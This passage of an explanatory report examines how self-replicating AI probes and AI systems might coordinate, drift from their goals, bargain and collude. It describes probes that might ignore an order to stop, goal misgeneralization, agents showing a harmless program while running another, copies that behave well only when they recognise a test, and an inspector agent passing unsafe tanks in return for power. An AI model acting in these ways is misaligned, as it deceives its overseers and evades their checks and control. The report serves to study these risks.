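| Hop | Probe speed | Time to replicate | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1% of light speed | 1,000 years | 20 million years |
| 10 light years | 1% of light speed | 10 years | 10.1 million years |
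| 100 light years | 1% of light speed | 1,000 years | 11 million years |
| 100 light years | 10% of light speed | 1,000 years | 2 million years |

Factories that worked a hundred times faster would only halve the crossing time, since the probes would still spend 1,000 years on each hop.

The number of probes could in principle grow much faster than the territory they occupy. If it doubled every 2,000 years, one probe would become 137 billion after 37 doublings, or 74,000 years, but the frontier would have moved only 370 light years. Barlow puts the number of stars within 100 light years of Earth at about 15,000. At the same density, there would be roughly 760,000 within 370 light years, leaving about 180,000 probes for each star. Most factories would have run out of new places to send their copies long before then, so distance would limit how fast the expansion could proceed.

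Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg describe a much faster expansion in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In their scenario, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power launchers that send probes straight to other galaxies at 50%, 80% or 99% of the speed of light. The six hours in the title are how long the Sun would take to supply the energy for the launches. At half the speed of light, a probe crosses 100,000 light years in 200,000 years, a hundredth of the time in the 10-light-year example.

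The two scenarios differ mainly in their engineering assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg consider replicating machines as light as 30 grams, while Barlow's probe has the mass of a large industrial complex. Mass matters because a kilogram moving at half the speed of light has about 3,100 times as much kinetic energy as one moving at 1% of the speed of light. Neither scenario is a forecast, and no one has built even a slow machine that copies itself from raw rock.

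### Joint decisions over long distances

A radio message cannot travel faster than light, so distance sets a minimum time for every joint decision. A contract under Smith's protocol needs three one-way messages before work can start: the announcement, the bid and the award.

| Between Earth and | One-way message | Question and answer | Announcement, bid and award |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
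| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–44 minutes | 9–66 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 12.7 years |
| A star 100 light years away | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years |

Agents on the Earth and the Moon could run a market or take a vote with little trouble, but nobody on Earth could steer a lunar rover away from a hole at the last moment. Agents on Mars could consult Earth about where to build a furnace, but they would have to stop it from overheating themselves. Today's probes often deal with the unexpected by entering a safe mode and waiting for orders. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, point out that a probe at Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, could not do this. It would have to repair faults, enter orbit and direct its smaller probes on its own.

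How much freedom a probe needs depends on its job. Hein and Baxter describe an "Explorer", which carries out a set programme in a system that astronomers have already studied. It could follow a detailed plan from Earth. Their "Philosopher" devises its own research in unfamiliar conditions, so it would have to decide what was worth studying. They also describe a "Founder", which builds a habitat for people, and an "Ambassador", which handles a meeting with extraterrestrial intelligence.

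Communication delay matters less for decisions that can be made slowly. Two colonies 10 light years apart need 30 years to exchange an announcement, a bid and an award, which is 1.5% of the 2,000 years that each generation takes in the 10-light-year example. As Barlow notes, neighbouring colonies could therefore agree on which stars each should explore. But probes travelling at half the speed of light would cover the 10 light years in 20 years, and could arrive before the negotiation was over. Agents that expand this fast would do better to divide the stars in advance, for instance with a rule that assigns them by number.

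Lost messages would also make it hard for distant agents to act together. Suppose agents on the Moon and agents on Mars must launch spacecraft on the same day or not at all. The Moon agents propose a date but will not launch until they know that the proposal has arrived. The Mars agents confirm the date but will not launch until they know that the confirmation has arrived, so the Moon agents must confirm that too, and so on. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, and have proved that if any message can go missing, no fixed number of confirmations makes it safe for both sides to act. In practice the agents would repeat their messages and accept a small risk, but each further confirmation would take minutes between the Moon and Mars, and years between stars.

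Barlow proposes managing distant colonies through a chain of command. Each colony reports to the colony that founded it and receives new instructions from it, so the chain leads back to Earth. Every 100 years, the first colonies ask Earth, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a yes, they send an order down the chain to stop building probes. The project would therefore end if humanity died out or lost interest, but a long failure of communications could also end it by mistake.

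An order to stop could catch up with a slow expansion, though the machines might not obey it. If the frontier is 10,000 light years away and moving at 0.5% of light speed when Earth sends the order, the message arrives after about 10,050 years. By then the frontier has advanced 50 light years, or five more hops. There is much less chance to change course with the fastest probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario. An order sent ten years after a probe has left at 99% of light speed takes another 990 years to reach it.

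### Keeping the same aim

Goal drift can begin with a copying error. At 10 light years per hop, crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 generations, and each one must copy its instructions for the next. Suppose one copy in a million contains an unnoticed change to the goal. A single line of descent would then have a 99% chance of reaching the far side of the galaxy with the goal intact. But Barlow expects about 400 billion factories, roughly one for each star, so around 400,000 would start with a new error.

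Most such errors would probably either do little harm or stop the probe from working. The dangerous ones would help a probe to multiply. For example, a change might cause probes to skip their scientific surveys and put all their resources into copying themselves. If this cut the time to replicate from 1,000 years to 10, their frontier would move almost twice as fast as that of the unaltered probes. They would reach most of the unoccupied stars first, and their descendants would inherit the change. In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman raised a similar fear, that mutated probes might consume the galaxy.

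Barlow thinks engineers could keep the risk low. He cites Keith Wiley's point that 400 billion replications is far fewer than the 10 million billion cell divisions in a human lifetime. This is only partly reassuring, because some of those divisions lead to cancer. Barlow's own precautions are more convincing. Most stars could receive robots without an assembler, which would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000. Software could also limit how many probes a factory makes and how many generations follow, although a software error could remove these limits.

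Digital copying also allows much stricter checks than biological copying. If each probe carries three separate copies of its instructions and follows the majority at every point, an error gets through only when two copies fail in the same place. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, this happens at most about three times in a trillion. Across 400 billion factories, the expected number of new errors falls from 400,000 to about one. A probe could also compute a short code from its full instructions and compare it with the code its parent sent. A mismatch would reveal almost any accidental change.

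These checks preserve a bad goal as faithfully as a good one, so a mistake in the original text would spread to every colony. Earth could correct it only by sending updates, which Barlow warns would make the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. Error-checking also works only for copies. If a colony designs a better AI model to replace its own, the new weights are supposed to be different, so comparing them bit by bit with the old ones would not reveal errors. The colony can only test how the new model behaves, and the tests may not include the situations that matter later.

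Even an exact copy of an AI agent can pursue a different goal in a new place. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, although its weights had not changed. During training, getting the coin and reaching the end had required the same behaviour, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered.

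Written goals have a similar weakness, because the reader has to connect the words to things in the world. Hein and Baxter argue that an AI system trained on the environments of our solar system would achieve almost nothing in surroundings unlike any of them. Their argument is about ability, but it applies to goals too. Barlow wants probes to follow a special procedure for planets with complex life. Suppose a probe finds mats of chemicals in an ocean that grow and repair themselves but have no cells. Two probes with identical instructions and slightly different data could disagree about whether this counts as life, even without a copying error.

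The damage from such a misreading depends on what the probe is allowed to do before it hears from Earth. Barlow offers two procedures for planets with complex life. In one, the probe reports its find, builds its factory, explores the system thoroughly and then waits for instructions. In the other, it reports and does nothing else until instructions arrive. A probe 50 light years away would wait at least 100 years for a reply, a short delay in a project that lasts millions of years. But both procedures start only once the probe has recognised the life. If it decides that the mats are just chemistry, it will build its factory and may never ask for instructions.

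## Why would AI systems with different aims keep an agreement?

AI systems with different aims would keep an agreement if each expected to lose by breaking it, or if they had made themselves unable to break it. Economists and political scientists have studied the first possibility for decades, mostly for firms and governments. The second may be easier for software, because one program can in principle read another and work out what it will do. The evidence on both is almost entirely mathematical and rests on assumptions that real AI systems may not meet.

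### Why a deal beats a fight

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want the same 100 units of metal on an asteroid. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each loses the equivalent of 10 units in the fight. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units leaves both better off than a fight. The range is 20 units wide because avoiding the fight saves 20 units in total, which the two can divide between them.

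The political scientist James Fearon proved a general version of this result in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would lose A and B the fractions *c*A and *c*B of the prize's value, then both prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to fighting. Fearon assumes that they can divide the prize finely and that neither likes gambling for its own sake. An AI system could easily violate the second assumption. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning 100 units, but needs 80 to build a telescope and has no use for fewer, a 60/40 split is worthless to it, and it may prefer to fight. But a random draw that gave A all 100 units with probability 0.6 would offer it the same chance without the damage of a war.

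The agents still have to choose a split within the range. One well-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If A gets *x* units, that product is (*x* − 50)(70 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 60. A then gets 60 units and B gets 40, so each gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting. A might prefer to divide the metal in proportion to what each could expect from a fight, which would give A 62.5 units.

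A disagreement about the rule could start a fight. If A refuses anything below 62.5 and B refuses anything below 40, they will fight over 2.5 units and waste 20. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence might not prevent this. AI systems could pick up incompatible ideas of fairness in training, or deliberately adopt a fixed minimum to avoid being exploited. Agreeing on a common rule is itself a bargaining problem, since each rule favours one side. Ideas of fairness also differ between human societies. In experiments where one person proposes how to share a sum and the other can reject the offer, the average offer among Western university students was usually 42–48%, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

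### Why agents may fight anyway

If a better deal always exists, wars between rational opponents need further explanation. Fearon considers three explanations: private information, an inability to make binding commitments, and goods that the sides cannot divide.

Private information can hide the range of deals that both sides would accept. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, but B has secretly improved its defences and puts its chance at 0.7, then A wants at least 50 units and B wants at least 60. B could reveal its defences, but that might show A how to get round them. If B merely claimed to be strong, A would have little reason to believe it, because a weak B would make the same claim.

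Uncertainty about the damage from a fight can have the same effect. Suppose both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.6, but A thinks a fight is equally likely to do B 10 or 35 units of damage. A makes one final demand. B will let A have up to 70 units if the damage to B would be low and up to 95 if it would be high. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A demands 95, it has an even chance of getting 95 and an even chance of a fight worth 50 to it, for an average of 72.5. So A demands 95 and accepts a 50% risk of a fight. Talking beforehand does not help, because B would claim that the damage would be low in either case. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, messages that do not themselves affect either side's payoff generally leave the risk of a fight unchanged.

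Two sides with no secrets may still fight if one is growing stronger. Suppose the asteroid yields 100 units a year for ten years, and the winner of a fight keeps everything from then on. A would win with probability 0.6 this year, but with probability 0.9 from next year, when its new factory opens. B compares two options:

- If it fights now, it can expect 40% of 1,000 units, minus the cost of 10, which is 390.
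- If it waits, A can offer it at most this year's 100 units. After that, A can hold B to what it could expect from a fight, which is 10% of 900 units minus 10, or 80. The total is 180.

B does better by fighting now. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 600 units and B 400 over the ten years, but once the factory opened, A would have reason to demand more. Such shifts in power could be common between groups of self-replicating machines. If their industry doubles every year, a group that starts one year earlier will be twice as large. Fearon notes that the rising side can sometimes prevent the war by giving away part of its new strength. Here, A could let B own and run half of the factory.

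A large advantage for whoever attacks first can also rule out a stable deal. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did. A would then need at least 65 units to stay peaceful and B at least 45, for a total of 110. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would prefer peace to a gunfight, but neither can trust the other to keep it. He doubts that an advantage this large has often caused wars by itself, and thinks first-strike advantages more often make war more likely by narrowing the range of deals.

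Fearon is least convinced by the third explanation, indivisible goods. A crater rim on the Moon might have room for only one launch system, but the agents could take turns, draw lots, or let one side pay the other. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems. Drawing lots for the crater rim, for example, settles the dispute only if the loser accepts the result.

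### Gains from different tastes

Agents that want different things can gain much more from a deal. Suppose there are 50 units of resources near Earth and 50 far away. A values each near unit at 1 and each far unit at 0.2, while B has the opposite tastes:

| Division | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets 25 near and 25 far units | 25 + 5 = 30 | 5 + 25 = 30 |
| A gets all the near units, B all the far ones | 50 | 50 |

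Specialising raises the total value from 60 to 100 without adding resources. It also makes fighting less attractive. All 100 units together are worth 60 to either side, so with the same odds and costs as before, A can expect 0.6 × 60 − 10 = 26 from a fight and B can expect 14. A fight would now destroy 60 units of value, compared with 20 when both sides wanted the same metal.

Such differences could arise from the agents' jobs. An agent that maintains satellites for people on Earth needs material nearby, while one that runs sensitive radio telescopes may prefer to be far from Earth's transmissions. But two agents that each want as much industry as possible have similar preferences, so they have little to gain from this kind of trade. Specialisation can also create the problem of shifting power, since the agent with the distant resources may find more beyond them and outgrow its partner.

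### When repetition keeps agents honest

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating by withdrawing their cooperation. Suppose A and B share the results of their mineral surveys every year. If both share honestly, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, each agent scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its payoffs are usually called *T* (5), *R* (3), *P* (1) and *S* (0).

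Now suppose each agent cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a point next year is worth compared with a point now. An agent that always cooperates gets

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ)

An agent that cheats gets *T* in the first year and *P* in every later year:

*T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating when

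δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

So an agent cooperates if a point next year is worth at least half as much to it as a point now.

Distance makes the condition stricter because the cheat keeps collecting 5 points until punishment arrives. If that takes *k* rounds, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least the *k*-th root of 0.5. Between the Sun and the nearest star, the news of a betrayal and the response to it would together take about nine annual rounds:

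| Distance between the agents | Years before punishment | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Most an agent can discount each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same site | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Nearest star beyond the Sun | 9 | 0.93 | 7.4% |
| 10 light years | 20 | 0.97 | 3.4% |
| 100 light years | 200 | 0.997 | 0.35% |

These figures apply if the victim can punish the cheat by radio, for example by withholding data. If the victim had to send a spacecraft at a tenth of the speed of light, punishment from the nearest star would take about 47 years, and δ would have to be at least 0.985.

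An AI system could be far more patient than a person, but δ also includes the chance that the relationship will continue. Suppose there is a 1% risk each year that one of the colonies fails or replaces its AI with one that does not keep the agreement. Even an agent that valued all years equally would then have a δ of 0.99. It could tolerate a delay of about 69 years, so the threat would stop working beyond about 34 light years. Goal drift would therefore limit agreements between colonies as well as the colonies' loyalty to Earth.

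The calculation also assumes that agents can detect cheating without error and that nobody knows when the last round will be. If the two sides knew that their dealings would end in year 1,000, neither would have a reason to cooperate that year, so a threat to stop cooperating then would not deter cheating in year 999, and so on back to the start. Even when the condition holds, agents that expect each other to cheat have no reason to stop cheating. Repetition also cannot help where a single betrayal eliminates the victim, as Fearon points out about his gunslingers.

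Distant colonies could most easily keep agreements about things like shared data, where a betrayal does little harm and the victim can stop cooperating. An agreement to leave a star unoccupied would be harder to enforce, because a colony that broke it could have a working industry there before anyone responded.

### The race for unclaimed stars

Without enforceable agreements about unclaimed stars, competition could determine what kind of colonists spread through space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of settlement in which each colony grows, launches "seeds" to other stars and keeps any star where its seed lands first. Hanson assumes that colonies make their own decisions, and that their values differ or can change. If the wave continues long enough, the colonies at the front will be those that travel at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the first settlers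 wanted.

Small differences in speed matter because they accumulate. If one group's frontier moves at 0.50% of the speed of light and another's at 0.51%, the faster group will be 100 light years ahead after a million years and will reach every new star first. At the front of Hanson's wave, an average of only one of the seeds a colony sends out survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonies could give up part of that growth for extra speed, and their descendants would take the lead.

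Colonists at the front would use the resources that support rapid growth and then move on. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. All the colonies might prefer to slow down and spend more on their own aims, but any colony that slowed down alone would lose the new stars to the others.

In March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested to Hanson on a mailing list that other colonists in the same area could enforce property rights. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson objected that the resources needed to catch colonists who had slipped ahead of the colonisation wave would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai also asked whether the race would affect only the borders between large, well-organised regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would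 have to model it to find out.

The race also depends on how settlement happens. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's model has short trips and many generations, so selection has time to act. If probes fly directly to distant destinations, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, there are few generations and competition may favour different strategies.

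Hanson's argument depends just as much on his assumption that values differ or can change. If every probe carried the same error-checked instructions, selection would have little variety to work on. A single fleet might therefore avoid the race, but two fleets with different aims would still compete. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Rival fleets would have the best chance to coordinate before they left, while they could still inspect each other's probes and divide the stars between them.

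### Commitments that another program can check

Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 and called the result a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other's and then makes a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could score more by submitting a different one.

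The simplest example contains a single rule: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat." If both players submit this program, which researchers call CliqueBot, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot cheats and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. But CliqueBot also cheats against programs that differ from it only trivially. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does.

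Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, get round this with programs that look for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but in fact both cooperate:

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, and FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does.
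2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, each finds what it is looking for, and both do cooperate. The programs' formal system can prove this "if … then" statement from their code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, covers exactly this situation. Whenever such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

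*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the same theorem to a FairBot that plays an exact copy of itself. The argument does not require identical code, so FairBots written in different programming languages can cooperate too. It also works with limited computing power, for a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

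FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would score more by cheating. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would cheat against a program that always cheats. The programs score as follows:

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a FairBot with different code | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always cheats |
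|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

An agent that can prove it will always help is therefore not safe among agents like PrudentBot, and would do better to show that its help is conditional.

Each of these programs sees the other's complete code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a strong assumption, since real agents may know little more than that they come from the same company or model family. In the paper's model, each program receives only a belief about what the other might be. In the paper's simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a simulation where successful programs spread at the expense of others.

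Language models can already predict fairly well how short strategies of this kind will behave. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

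These were short Python programs, which are much easier to read than a neural network's weights. But an AI system could let a short program like these make one particular decision. For example, A and B could give such a program sole control of a shared fuel depot, and it would release fuel to each only while the other's deliveries continue. The commitment would hold only if neither agent could rewrite the program or take the fuel by force.

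### Merged goals and joint successors

AI systems might also stop being separate parties. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai suggests that they could combine their utility functions and become a single agent. A utility function gives every outcome a number that represents how much an agent prefers it. The merged agent would maximise a weighted sum:

*U* = *w* × *U*A + (1 − *w*) × *U*B

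Merging works well with the near and far resources and equal weights. A near unit adds 0.5 to the sum if it serves A's aim and 0.1 if it serves B's, so the merged agent uses all the near units for A's aim and the far units for B's. Each aim gets 50, as before. Fearon's commitment problem also disappears, because there is no longer a separate A that could break its promise when its factory opens.

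A weighted sum of two agents' aims can give everything to one aim if both need the same resource. Suppose A and B try to copy the 60/40 split of the asteroid by giving A's aim a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. If value is proportional to the amount of metal, each unit adds 0.6 when it serves A's aim and 0.4 when it serves B's, so the merged agent uses all of it for A's. The weights do produce a 60/40 split under some kinds of diminishing returns, such as when value grows with the logarithm of the amount. Otherwise, the agents would have to write the shares into the merged agent's goal.

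The agents must also agree on a common scale for their values. If B reported values ten times as large as its real ones, the merged agent would use both the near and the far units for B's aim. Even if merging solves the commitment problem, the agents must still bargain over the weights and check each other's reports, because each has private information about its own values.

Dai concludes that AI systems that merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on sharing the protection of such laws. Dai also concludes that an AI that people can shut down or change might be unable to merge with one that they cannot, which could put the first AI at a disadvantage.

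Agents without explicit utility functions could instead build a successor together. They would negotiate what it should pursue, inspect its training, and then transfer their machines to it. One agent might keep its machines while the other handed over everything. They could reduce this risk by transferring the machines in 20 equal steps, so that cheating at any step would gain an agent at most 5% of its partner's machines. An agent could also hide a weakness in the successor that only it knew how to exploit. This risk is harder to deal with, since the weakness might not become apparent until the transfer was complete.

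Developers could avoid both risks by building one joint system from the start. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this option alongside separate systems with compatible ways of bargaining. It thinks developers may find a joint system easier to agree on than their AI systems would later, because the developers know less about which side any particular arrangement would favour. They would still have to divide its benefits between them.

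### Do AI systems coordinate better than people?

Dai thinks AI systems will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people do. Sceptics point out that today's trained networks may lack the explicit utility functions that would make this easy. Without them, "merging" two networks is no better defined than merging two people's values. One answer is that each network could score possible outcomes, and the merged system could add the scores. This is possible in principle, but the scores may be unreliable for outcomes unlike those in the networks' training, and a system searching for the highest total may find exactly those outcomes. Another answer is that AI systems might develop clearer goals as they improve themselves, because clear goals would protect them from drift and manipulation, but no experiment has shown that this happens.

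The code may also be unreadable, even to another AI. Two agents that exchange billions of weights may learn as little as two people who exchange brain scans. A more capable AI might learn to interpret the weights, but by then its partner might also be more complex. The proof-based results do not solve this problem, because they apply only to programs that the other side can prove things about.

A could instead try to learn from B's behaviour by running a copy of B in thousands of simulated situations, which no one can do with a person. If the copy kept its word in all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, A could be about 95% confident that B would break it in fewer than one case in 1,000. But this holds only if the tests resemble the real situation. A copy that recognises a test can behave well in it, even if B would break the agreement when the stakes are real. Convincing simulations may be as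 hard for AI systems to build as they are for people, though far more capable systems might manage it, especially when testing weaker ones.

Similarity gives AI systems another possible advantage. An agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its exact copy may reason that both will make the same choice, so cooperation gives 3 points and cheating gives 1. The match need not be perfect. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *q*, cooperation has the higher expected score when

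3*q* > *q* + 5(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. Critics of this reasoning object that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, so cheating still gains points whatever the copy does. As Barasz and colleagues note, it is controversial whether knowing that the other player thinks alike is enough to justify cooperation. The argument is also weaker for agents that share a model but have different instructions, because they may no longer choose alike.

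All these methods assume that the program an agent shows is the one it runs. An agent could present a harmless program for inspection while a different one runs its factories. Two agents in the same data centre could ask the operator to confirm which program controls what. Agents around different stars would have no such operator unless they had sent one, and its report would be years old when it arrived.

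## When does cooperation among AI systems become collusion?

Cooperation among AI systems becomes collusion when it is unwanted, but authors disagree about whose objection counts and on what grounds. Some look for secrecy or a broken rule, and others for a victim. The choice matters in practice because a monitor that checks only for secrecy would miss a coalition of AI systems that announced its plans.

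### Three ways a group can go wrong

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of AI groups by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but get in each other's way, as when two driving models pulled over to opposite sides of the road. In conflict, agents with partly different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. For example, two AI systems might fight over an asteroid and destroy part of its value.

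Agents collude when they cooperate in a setting where people wanted them to compete or to check one another. Suppose one agent on the Moon welds pressure tanks and another inspects them. If the inspector passes every tank in return for extra power, the two have cooperated successfully but made the station less safe.

Hammond and colleagues write that conflict and collusion may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because they arise from the agents' goals and not from a lack of skill. Collusion also threatens safety methods that rely on one AI system to look for faults in another.

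No definition of collusion has universal support. Hammond and colleagues describe the usual one as secretive cooperation at the expense of others, typically against a law, rule or ethical standard. For AI, they broaden the definition to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, for three reasons. A simple trading program may have no intentions, existing law may not cover what AI systems do, and a group of agents may share a harmful goal without ever having had a reason to compete. The broader definition leaves open who must not want the cooperation, which matters because the members of a cartel usually do want it.

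### Broken rules and victims

Two papers from July 2025 tie collusion more closely to wrongdoing. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, define it as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended and benefits the colluders at others' expense. The definition fits their simulations, in which agents spread false stories on a social network or post fake reviews in an online shop. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats collusion as fraud committed jointly by several agents. The laboratory rated models on six other risks but not on collusion, which it said cannot be judged from a model's capabilities alone.

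Some rule-based definitions of collusion do not require secrecy. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026), say that collusion usually means a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. Under any such definition, agents that did something harmful together would not be colluding if the designer had forgotten to forbid it. A working group led by Lewis Hammond avoided this problem in Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1* by defining collusion as cooperation between AI agents that negatively affects humans, whether or not it is secret or breaks rules.

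Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the victim into a formula. They leave out secrecy and intention because the harm is the same without them. A joint policy is a list that states how each agent will act in every situation it might observe. Let *U*i(*p*) be the payoff that agent *i* can expect under joint policy *p*. Moving from *p* to *p′* is collusive if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and

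*U*j(*p′*) > *U*j(*p*) for every colluder *j*

*U*i(*p′*) < *U*i(*p*) for every victim *i*

The researchers call this weak collusion. Strong collusion also requires both policies to be Nash equilibria, where no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Suppose two agents, A and B, mine ice on the Moon and sell water to a habitat. The payoffs are invented:

| Joint policy | A | B | Habitat |
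|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Both charge a high price | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Both charge a high price, but most customers go to A | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Moving from the first row to the second is collusive. The habitat loses just as much when moving from the first row to the third, but that move is not collusive because B loses too.

Such cases occur in experiments. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which four agents collect apples, keep a river clean and can briefly freeze a neighbour. When two of them colluded, the average score of the other two fell from 5.54 to 0.32. The colluders' own average fell from 6.79 to 5.87, a change small enough to be chance. The formula also requires the colluders to gain, and their scores show no gain.

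The formula can also classify independent actions as collusion. For example, if A and B had each been giving the habitat free water and independently decided to stop, both would gain and the habitat would lose.

Another approach is to measure the damage to the group's assigned task. *Colosseum* (Nakamura et al., 2026) does this with regret, the gap between what a group achieves and what it could have achieved through full cooperation. If four agents could have mined 100 tonnes of ice but mined only 80 because two pursued a side project, the regret is 20 tonnes. Incompetence can also cause regret, so regret alone doesn't prove collusion.

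### Payoffs, roles and communication

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, make three objections to Foxabbott and colleagues' definition.

They doubt that anyone can assign the payoffs. A language model may have no consistent preferences, and what the agents gain may be irrelevant. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, no agent was worse off, and the harm fell on a company outside the group. Strong collusion's requirement of Nash equilibria raises a similar problem because it assumes that agents act strategically.

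Another objection is that the roles of colluder and victim may not be fixed. A and B might gain at C's expense one month, and B and C at A's expense the next. Over a year, the gains and losses could cancel out, so comparing total payoffs would reveal no victims.

Rose and colleagues consider communication essential to collusion, because agents that do not communicate are merely coordinating or cooperating. Under their definition, a group colludes if its members have communicated and this leads them all to take harmful actions. An outside party, such as the platform's operator, decides which actions are harmful. Ideally, an investigator would show that an agent would have acted differently without the messages. But that requires rerunning events with the messages removed, so in practice they rely on correlation.

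The objection to payoffs is weaker in markets, where a firm's profit can serve as its payoff regardless of what goals, if any, its software has. An analyst can also include an outside victim in the game as a player with a payoff but no moves. Outside markets, the objection is hard to answer because nobody knows what a language model gains from a correct answer on a test.

Rose and colleagues define the communication requirement broadly, counting indirect messages through other agents and even the observation of what another agent did earlier. Their definition would rule out collusion between the two miners that stopped their free deliveries independently, but not between two miners that raised their prices after watching each other's.

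Letting an outsider decide what is harmful also has a drawback. If an operator gives a harmful order and the agents agree to refuse it, the operator could call the refusal harmful and accuse the agents of collusion.

### Five separate questions

Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks separately who suffers, whether the principals authorised the cooperation, whether it is hidden, whether the agents communicated, and whether they intended it. The answers can combine in many ways:

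| Case | Who suffers? | Did the principals authorise it? | Is it hidden? | Did the agents communicate? | Did they intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fleet builds a lunar station under orders | Nobody, if the plan is sound | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents share answers on a test meant to be taken alone | The testers and anyone who relies on the scores | No | Usually | Yes | Yes, though they may not know the rule |
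| Sellers' pricing programs keep prices high | Buyers | Each firm approved its own program, but perhaps not the joint result | The prices are public, the reasons for them are not | Only through prices | Hard to say |
| Agents openly refuse a harmful order together | The principal, whose plan fails | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An openly declared AI coalition takes resources people need | The people who go without | No | No | Yes | Yes |

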